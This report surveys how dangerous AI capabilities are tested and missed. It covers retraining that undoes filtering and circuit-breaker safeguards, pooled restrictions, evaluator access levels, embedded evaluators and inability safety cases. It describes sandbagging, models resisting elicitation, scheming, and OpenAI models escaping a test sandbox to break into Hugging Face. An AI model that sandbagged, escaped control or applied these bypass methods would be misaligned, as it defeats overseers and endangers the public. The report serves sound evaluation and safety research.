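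O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, almost 600 times as much text as in the GRAM test. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to this retraining throughout. According to the researchers' paper, others had undone existing safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' answers about biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's processing of unwanted requests.

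Even so, O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can manage 100 steps could probably manage thousands more. Good text may be harder to get than computing time, since theirs came from WMDP, a collection of documents and test questions that cost more than $200,000 to make. They also warn that other attacks would probably recover more.

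The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. The researchers prepared 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The models performed well with the abstract because they could find the answers in a passage about biological threats, even though they lacked the facts themselves. A tester who asked the questions only without the abstracts would have concluded that the models couldn't answer them, even though a search tool could supply the missing facts.

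(This may be less alarming than it sounds, because a person with the search tool could read the same passage. The model adds more when the task requires combining many sources or following a long argument, which these questions did not test.)

Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put the answer in the prompt. An evaluator who tried retraining and prompting only separately would have missed this weakness.

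A company that keeps its weights private could exploit the difference between knowing facts and being able to use them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a model connected to a database of sensitive knowledge and giving everyone else the same model without it. The database would serve the same purpose as a GRAM module, and a test without the database would not cover the trusted users' version.

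A reply in the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work makes a related argument for removing knowledge even if a model can learn from its prompt. When users reach a model through an interface, its developer can watch for prompts that contain large amounts of virology, and the user has to pay for the model to process all that text.

*Deep Ignorance* also suggests that a model's test score can rise without the model gaining knowledge. The researchers trained models on deliberately false biology, hoping to suppress the real knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. False text can't teach the right answers, so the researchers suspect that it made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. On the original WMDP biology test, for example, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore relied on versions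 of the test that make such shortcuts harder.

### Combining restrictions

GRAM requires the developer to choose the sensitive subjects before training. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, start with a finished model and look for parts to restrict. They split large tables of weights into ordered components and train the model briefly so that it still works when some of the later components are missing. They can then restrict the model by using fewer components at chosen places in the network. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 84 such places with ten levels each, which gives 10^84 configurations.

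There are too many possible restrictions to test them all, so a program searches for ones that lower the model's score on hazardous biology, chemistry or hacking questions without lowering its score on ordinary subjects. The researchers used half of the questions for the search and looked at the results on the other half only once. On the unseen questions, the chosen restrictions lost at least half of their effect, and the one meant to weaken hacking knowledge raised the hacking score. An evaluator who tested these restrictions on the questions used to select them would have greatly overestimated how much they removed.

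The researchers then combined restrictions, as a company might for a user who should not have access to hazardous biology or hacking capabilities. At each place in the network, the combined configuration uses the lower of the two levels. In the small models Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B, adding a second restriction typically suppressed the unwanted subject further on the unseen questions.

Vanagas and colleagues prove that suppressed subjects stay suppressed when restrictions are combined if, roughly, restricting a model further never makes a restricted subject easier to bring out. Their experiments include individual exceptions to this assumption, although none was statistically significant for the combined restrictions. The proof therefore gives testers reason to expect that a combination will work, but they still need to check that it does.

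Two restrictions that each seemed harmless could together damage the model's knowledge of ordinary subjects and its ability to write fluently. Suppose a model scores the right answer to a question 10 points above the wrong one, and each restriction reduces that margin by 6. The model still answers correctly under either restriction alone, but not under both. The same could happen on every question, so testing the restrictions separately can't rule out any amount of damage from combining them. A tester could then mistake general damage for the removal of one particular ability.

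Users with different restrictions can also share their answers. To assess a group, Vanagas and colleagues take the highest level that any member has at each place in the network. In three cases, the result was exactly the unrestricted model, because the members' restrictions affected different places. This is probably a cautious estimate, since people who exchange answers still can't run the unrestricted network. But a company that tested each user's configuration separately would not know what the group could do.

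The paper's claims cover only people who send queries to the model and cannot change its weights. Its restrictions do not withstand further training.

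## What access outside evaluators get

Most of the experiments above used open models or models the researchers had trained themselves, so the researchers could fine-tune, probe or edit them freely. An outside evaluator testing a company's unreleased model can use only the access points the company grants, for as long as the company allows.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide what a company can grant evaluators into access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before.

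| Level | The model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text in and out, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the model's reasoning, filters on or off | The company's standing instructions to the model, its tools, sensitive topics in the training data, how the filters work, the company's word on its own test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's examples, sampling controls, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Also tool and sampling settings, and how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
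| AL3 | Also activations and gradients, training towards any objective, the filters themselves | Also a breakdown of the training data, the design of the harness, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples as grey-box access, presumably because a company can offer it through an interface and keep the weights on its own servers. (Their descriptions don't always fit the table. They say that evaluators at AL1 lack the time to design new tests, but AL1 has the same 20-day minimum as AL2.)

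Evaluators with AL1 access can catch false negatives caused by safeguards. They could have switched off Fable 5's filters, so they would not have mistaken the filters' effect for a lack of hacking skill. They could also build a better harness, as Google's team did for GPT-4 Turbo, and read the model's reasoning for signs of a refusal.

But AL1 can miss abilities that only training brings out, as with Cedar in the auditing game and the models unlearned by representation rerouting.

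An evaluator with AL2 could catch both of those. Word probabilities would also reveal an ability like the one hidden in the logic test, where the small model always answered YES. But fine-tuning still requires a suitable demonstration, which the blue team lacked for Oak. AL2 also excludes activations, so an evaluator couldn't train decoders to look for unlearned facts.

Evaluators with AL3 access can use such decoders, but they might well have missed the ability in the model that combined a password lock with circuit breaking, which resisted both fine-tuning and the activation edit. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The case for AL3 therefore rests on experiments with open models.

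Evaluators sometimes miss a capability more for lack of information than for lack of access to the model. If a developer deleted a GRAM module before handing over a model, fine-tuning and probing could not reveal what the module contained. The evaluator would need to know that another configuration existed, and the taxonomy has no entry for missing parts of a network.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or when a release depends on the results. This is somewhat circular, because a company that expects a small jump would choose AL1, the level least likely to reveal that the jump was large.

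### What the European Code and AEF-1 ask for

Charnock and colleagues also describe what companies commit to when they sign the European Union's Code of Practice. They cite Appendix 3.2 on elicitation, which covers the risk that a test draws out too little of a model's ability or fails to detect sandbagging. Under Appendix 3.3, evaluators must assess how well safeguards work, including when someone is trying to defeat them.

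Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should receive the company's instructions to the model, its training data, test sets and past results where the risk and the method call for them. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Under Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release, outside evaluators should get the model versions with the fewest safeguards and see the reasoning those versions write out.

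The Code accepts best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes as standards of "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but the match is their own interpretation, and the levels do not come from the Code. Part of it depends on their argument that evaluators should also get the least restricted versions before release, because the cost and risk are about the same as for monitoring afterwards. A company could dispute that inference. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, and that meeting best practice or even the state of the art may not be enough to comply.

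AEF-1 is a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. It also has evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

The AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access to a model when its users have that access. The recommendation doesn't cover cases where someone steals the weights of a model that users could not fine-tune.

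### Four business days

Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. (Elsewhere in the same paper, they say one week.)

A year later, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and still got only four days, a fifth of the time AEF-1 says is often necessary. An official at Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

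Time also acts as an access point, because it determines which of the others an evaluator can use. An evaluator who has permission to fine-tune but no time to prepare demonstrations is effectively back at AL1, as the blue team was with Oak. Building a harness and completing long runs also take time. Each attempt at an Erdős problem could last 72 hours, so SecureBio's six calendar days would have allowed two full-length attempts in succession, with no time to learn from the second.

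Charnock and colleagues think deeper access can partly make up for a short test. For example, an evaluator who can see word probabilities can estimate a success rate from fewer samples. Extra documents help less because evaluators don't have time to read them.

A longer test also has a drawback. The company may keep changing the model during those 20 business days, so the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluator tested.

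### The checkpoint that nobody outside could test

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity test. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards.

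Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint, the version about to go on sale, could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. That seems right for the model mainly responsible. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails also took part. A thorough outside test of Sol might therefore have given some warning, but it could not have measured a more capable model that outsiders had never seen.

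The incident was mainly a failure to control the models, and it didn't overturn a finding that they couldn't hack. But it shows how a model's failure on a test can mislead people about what a company's models can do. The result applies to the checkpoint tested, and the company may already be using a stronger one. For example, AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, and one was stronger than the other.

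UK AISI describes testing repeatedly: when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, when a company adds tools or a fine-tuning interface, and when outside research makes new abilities reachable. In the last case, a negative result can go out of date without any change to the model, as when Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score.

One trial earlier in the year had already given evaluators access to more than final checkpoints. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents inside these companies act against their developers' wishes.

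### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a company over a longer period, with access similar to an employee's. This arrangement could reduce the problems with both time and checkpoints, since the evaluator can follow a model through training instead of waiting for a release.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that no law requires outside evaluations.

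By the end of November, the two companies had announced these arrangements, among others:

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams; no veto on findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
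| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with less access than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with selected models and checkpoints |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from that run |
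| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of model internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* is the main source for Anthropic's terms. METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

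OpenAI gives access according to what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators, including the research nonprofit Transluce, but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The table lists access only to selected checkpoints, so an evaluator who finds no sign of a capability in those has learned little about whether the others have it.

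Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but cannot object merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

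More of this work concerns what models tend to do than what they are able to do. The same checkpoints, tools and computing power would help with both, but an evaluator looking for covert misbehaviour won't necessarily measure how well a model writes exploits.

The evaluators' independence is also in doubt, since the companies choose them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture is a poor choice by that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

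METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products without paying the full computing costs.

### Leaks, misuse and staff time

Companies have real reasons to limit evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues note that even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model or studies its filters learns how to defeat them, and a malicious one could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry ideas from one to another, which is why Anthropic withholds its architecture from METR, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR's embedded team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who deal with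 Anthropic on other projects.

Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a long test can delay a release. Testing with weakened safeguards is also risky, even when everyone involved means well. The Hugging Face attack began in such a test.

Many of the proposed remedies come from other industries. Evaluators can work on the company's premises or through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Companies can issue temporary accounts, log what evaluators do, and have them sign confidentiality agreements. A single liaison and a common standard such as AEF-1 would shorten negotiations. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is already feasible. The measures they list are ordinary, but they report no trial of AL2 as a whole, so the burden on a company's staff is still unknown.

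Evaluators also have reason to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance could train its model on them, deliberately or not. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy".

Google DeepMind tried a technical solution in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running the model and the test together in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment on Google's cloud, so that the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested it with unreleased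 prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AISI had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

Isaac and colleagues mainly worry that a model will score too high because it has seen the questions. In a test for dangerous capabilities, keeping the questions secret might also prevent a false negative, since a developer that knew them could train the model to refuse or fail them.

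Testing in the enclave may not draw out the model's best performance. Evaluators in the pilot had black-box access, meaning they sent prompts and collected responses, so they could have missed anything that only fine-tuning or a better harness would reveal. The software can run confidential code from both sides, so an evaluator might eventually use it to fine-tune or probe a model without seeing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must first become more efficient and easier to operate.

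Double-blind testing could also make misuse harder to spot. If a company can't see the prompts, it can't tell whether somebody is using a helpful-only model to plan an attack.

### Access that can test a claim

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an objection to all of this in its title. The auditing game supports that objection, because the blue team had deep access and still misjudged most of the models. A company could truthfully announce that outsiders had employee-like access for months and found nothing, and the public would not know what they had looked for.

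Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which appeared six days later, offers a possible answer. The developer states its safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or refute them and publishes the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) also defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's claims. Its four assurance levels range from system audits over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

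Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four draft claims about scheming. One is that a model never attempted to subvert its developers during internal use. To test this claim, an evaluator needs access to the records of that use. A single recorded attempt would refute it, but confirming it is much harder, because the records would have to cover all internal use and the evaluator would have to recognise every attempt.

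A capability claim can likewise specify the access needed to test it. "The model cannot hack" is too vague to test. An evaluator with AL2 access, and enough time to write the 500 examples, can try to refute the claim "After fine-tuning on 500 worked exploits, the model still exploits fewer than one in twenty of these overflows", but an evaluator with only AL1 access can't test it.

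## How a claim that a capability is absent is argued

A claim about one in twenty overflows is narrow enough to test, but a company that wants to release the model needs a broader conclusion, that nobody could use it to cause serious harm. An inability argument is meant to connect the narrow claim to the broader one. The argument is that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it, or somebody using it, tried.

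*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that a system is safe, the first of which is inability. The second, control, relies on safeguards that would stop the system. The third is trustworthiness, where developers accept that the system could do harm but claim that it won't. The fourth, deference, relies on the judgment of other AI systems that people have reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the abilities that developers test for.

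### Six premises, and what breaks them

The standard inability argument has six premises. The table applies each premise to the buffer overflows and gives a failure from the earlier experiments that would make that premise false.

| Premise | In the overflow example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The testers have listed the ways to cause the harm | The list includes an amateur who asks for a finished exploit | An access point missing from the list, such as a scanning product that runs on a less restricted version, or users who pool their answers |
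| A model that fails the proxy tasks (safe substitutes for the harm) can't do anything on the list | A model that can't exploit practice programs can't exploit real ones | A task that demands something extra, as when a mathematics benchmark accepts only proofs that a computer can check |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning | It still fails after training on 500 worked exploits | A filter, a forgetful harness or a small token budget that causes the failure, or too few attempts to catch a rare success |
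| Fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do | The 500 examples were good enough | Demonstrations of the wrong task, as with Oak, or a model that resists training, as with the combined password lock and circuit breaking |
| The model won't gain the ability while it is in use | No update or new tool changes the result | A better harness, a search tool that supplies missing facts, or a module that the developer switches back on |
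| The testers are about as good as the users, and the model itself, at finding ways to cause the harm | Attackers have no trick that the testers lack | Attackers with more tokens, better examples or more time |

A single broken premise is enough to sink the conclusion, even though the test score remains correct.

The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise. Clymer and colleagues give four reasons why fine-tuning on human demonstrations might fail to bring out an ability: the model might be able to do the task by a different method from the one demonstrated, the training might go badly, the examples might be too few or too similar, or an advanced model might resist the training on purpose. They still regard this kind of fine-tuning as the best available test, and think a failure after reward-based training is weaker evidence that the ability is absent. Researchers studying locked models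 have since measured some of these problems.

The last two premises are about the future and about other people, so no test can establish them directly. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of the task. If the model can't exploit an overflow even when told which line is faulty, it is presumably further from attacking a real network than a model that fails only at the last step. Their example of a comfortable margin is GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

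How far a model seems to fall short of a capability depends on the access point where it is tested. GPT-4 Turbo seemed far from good at exploiting buffer overflows until Project Naptime gave it a better harness.

### From an attacker to a score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work out what an inability argument would look like for hacking. They start with the broad claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into narrower claims until a test result can support each one.

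The template first divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring to address novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer picks risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person with no security training uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

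The developer then chooses proxy tasks, here two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The pass mark is the performance of a cybersecurity apprentice. If a non-expert using the AI system does as well, the system has provided dangerous help. The developer can test this by having people work with the model or by running the model as an agent. The developer must also argue that the test drew out as much of the model's ability as the risk model requires.

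Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest risk models first. If a system can't help with those, they reason, it is unlikely to be a high concern elsewhere. This may not hold for models whose skills are uneven. A model that gets stuck on an ordinary office network, as Mythos Preview did in Cooling Tower, may be useless to an amateur but could still help an expert, who could get past that part unaided and use the model only for the rest.

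The template also records defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. Several of them concern people more than models:

- Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the system does badly.
- Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete.
- A state might own a private collection of software flaws and fine-tune the model on better examples than the evaluators have.
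- A novel attack could do its damage before monitoring catches it, and a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

The suggested remedy for some of these gaps is to set the pass mark low enough that a model could do moderately better in the real world without reaching the level of capability that matters. Other gaps remain, including the template's unsupported assumption that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate ability.

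### Giving the tester every advantage

A bounding test addresses the premise that testers are as good as attackers. The developer uses a stand-in who has every advantage the attacker would have, and preferably more. If the stand-in fails, the attacker should fail too.

Suppose a company is worried about a lone attacker who can only use its interface. The company could hire a hundred specialists, give them a helpful-only model and let them fine-tune it. It would then mostly need to compare the two sides' people, skills and money, which is much easier than estimating everything the model could ever do.

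The comparison holds only while conditions stay the same. If someone later publishes a better harness than the specialists had, the lone attacker can download it. A company that still controls the weights can rerun the test with the new harness and withdraw the model if the model now succeeds. Once the weights are public, the company can still rerun the test, but Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can take an open model offline, because anyone may already have a copy.

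If a model's weights are public, the test team standing in for its users would have to match everyone who will ever download it, including people with training methods that don't exist yet. No team can do that, so the developer has to forecast how much those methods will add to the model's capabilities and leave a margin for it.

When the concern is what the model might do by itself, testers use a copy of it as the stand-in. They train or prompt the copy to behave as harmfully as it can and treat its score as an upper limit for the original. This is harder to justify because there is nothing to count. Human demonstrations may teach the copy to work like a person when the original has a better method. The original might also behave differently in a situation the testers failed to reproduce.

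### Objections to one published case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as who checks its work. It then cited tests indicating that the model lacks at least one of these.

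Six outside reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, spent about a day a week on this case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests. One of its strongest objections is that severe harm may not require stealth, in which case even good tests showing that a model lacks stealth would not show that it is safe. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. This took no stealth, only access to a system that could push changes to millions of machines.

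(The reviewers' second example is weaker. A trading firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a bad software release. They define severe harm as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths, among other criteria, so by the loss figure this one falls short.)

The reviewers also could not tell what DeepMind meant by "the model", because the published case doesn't specify whether it covers only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. It also doesn't specify how long the conclusion holds. That matters because a model is more useful when it is aware of its situation, so DeepMind is working to increase the ability it claims the model lacks.

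Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, later tried to reuse DeepMind's case for a hypothetical customer, a robotics company that wants Gemini 2.5 to write code for its products. They list eleven unresolved objections to the inability part of the argument and rate three of them as highly serious.

The argument that a capability is absent could fail in three ways. The model might recognise the test and change its behaviour. Tools, memory and accumulated context might give the deployed system a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked. Finally, both halves of the argument rest on the same kind of test, so a flaw in the method would undermine both.

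Another objection is that the human baselines are noisy, which reverses the comparison between people and the model on two of five tasks. A further objection is that one set of awareness tests included no precautions against sandbagging. Comparing a model's stealth with a person's could also understate the risk, because the model might get past its overseers by a method no human would use.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the robotics company should rely on controls, and they plan to drop the inability argument from future versions. They also argue that DeepMind's case never rested on inability alone, because it assumes that Google's staff oversee the model. A customer gets the model without that oversight, so DeepMind's argument doesn't apply to the customer's use of it.

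### How far a failed test should move belief

As an invented example, suppose an evaluator thinks before testing that there is a 20% chance that a model can write working exploits. The test misses this ability in 40% of the models that have it. For simplicity, assume that a model without the ability always fails.

Imagine 1,000 models like this one. Of the 200 that have the ability, 80 fail the test. The other 800 all fail. So 80 of the 880 failures come from models with the ability, and the chance that the evaluator's model is one of them has dropped from 20% to 9%. In general, with a prior chance π and a miss rate m,

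P(present after a failure) = πm / (πm + 1 − π)

A second failure may or may not lower this further. It depends on why the tests miss things.

| Tests that the model has failed | Models with the ability that fail them all, out of 200 | Chance that this model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20% |
| One | 80 | 9% |
| Two, with independent misses | 32 | 4% |
| Two, where the second misses 80% of what the first missed | 64 | 7% |
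| Two, where the second misses everything the first missed | 80 | 9% |

If the model needs a debugger and both tests run without one, the second test adds no evidence that the capability is absent. Four failed tests would bring the chance of missing a capability the model has below 1% if their misses were independent, but no number of tests would do so if they all missed for the same reason.

Two tests are more likely to fail for different reasons if they use different access points. Five kinds of prompt test gave closely related results on the unlearned models, while fine-tuning recovered knowledge that none of the prompts had. So an evaluator with time for two tests should probably use fine-tuning or a new harness for the second, rather than another set of prompts.

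The miss rate is the hardest number to obtain. If it were 80%, the first failure would lower the chance that the model has the capability only from 20% to 17%. Evaluators can estimate the rate by running the whole procedure on locked models known to have the capability, but those models may be unusually easy to unlock. The main round of the auditing game had only two sandbagging models, too few to estimate the rate.

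*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* weighs evidence in a similar way, by asking whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. It reports categories instead of numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. It rates the results as moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show expert stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that the model lacks such stealth in actual use.

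### OpenAI trains gpt-oss to do its worst

In August 2025, OpenAI was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let outsiders retrain the model. The company therefore had to ask whether anyone could train it to the level its safety framework calls High. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes what amounts to a bounding test. Using the company's own reinforcement learning system, OpenAI's researchers stood in for an attacker who has technical skill, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

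The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises with access to a terminal.

The model as released scored zero on one biology test with long written answers because it refused to answer, but after the training it scored higher than the human experts.

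The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. The researchers also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and lost on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't help.

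OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model "did not reach High capability" in either field, even with robust fine-tuning. This is a much better claim than "the model refuses dangerous requests" because it names the method and addresses what someone who has the weights could do.

The margin below High looks thin in biology, however, because OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that field. The argument also depends heavily on o3's rating being correct, because any mistake in that rating carries over to gpt-oss. Finally, the tests scored the model's answers, but High is defined by what novices achieve with the model's help.

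Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss, which they considered similar to the released model. They relied mainly on reward-based training, and tried demonstrations and other scaffolding only briefly, for hacking. Clymer and colleagues regard failures of reward-based training as weaker evidence that a capability is absent. In biology, this weakness matters less than it would for a model that never succeeds, because gpt-oss gave plenty of correct answers to reward.

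"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had seen about twice as much biology, instead of trying to restore the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's training data. The two models did about equally well on the biology tests, which suggests but doesn't prove that more biology text wouldn't have produced a quick gain. The paper also leaves out self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, on the grounds that gpt-oss was nowhere near the High threshold in it.

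OpenAI also argued that other open models were already about as capable in biology. The researchers retrained only gpt-oss, and the other models might have improved just as much, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. This bias strengthens OpenAI's argument, but it also means that nobody had measured the worst case for the other models.

OpenAI could not enforce an expiry date on either argument. If someone finds a much better way to train gpt-oss, the company can withdraw its conclusion, but it cannot recall the weights it has released.

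### "Do not reach" and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's highest capability level is Critical. When it introduced the GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, OpenAI called them a meaningful step up in cybersecurity but said they "do not reach" that level, according to the commentary *GPT-5.6*. In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, Reuters reported.

Saying "do not reach" requires support for all six premises of an inability argument at every access point that matters, while saying "cannot rule out" requires only doubt about at least one premise. A company could say "cannot rule out" after a single worrying test or no test at all, so an outsider cannot infer from it which access points OpenAI had tried or how close Astra came.

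The same evidence might allow either wording, because the wording reflects how much risk a company accepts as well as what its tests found. After two independent failures in the invented example, there is a 4% chance that the model has the ability. One company might round that down to "does not reach", while another might decide that 4% is too high for a model that could attack critical infrastructure.

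The cautious wording sensibly puts the burden of proof on showing that a capability is absent. A weak test leads to more protection if a company strengthens its protections whenever it can't rule a capability out than if it waits until a test demonstrates the capability. OpenAI resolved the question about Astra on 1 September by classifying it as the company's first model at the Critical level.

Less than three months after the decision on Astra, OpenAI had a new configuration to assess. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the next version had a system card by late November. The card has its own sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement threats.

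### Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It based this mostly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to fall short of CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1.

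Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it held the judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 can't remove that uncertainty, because if the tests missed an ability in Mythos 5.1, they would probably miss it in Opus 5.5 too, as in the last row of the belief table. The second result shows that the two models behave alike in those tests, but it adds little evidence that either is below the threshold.

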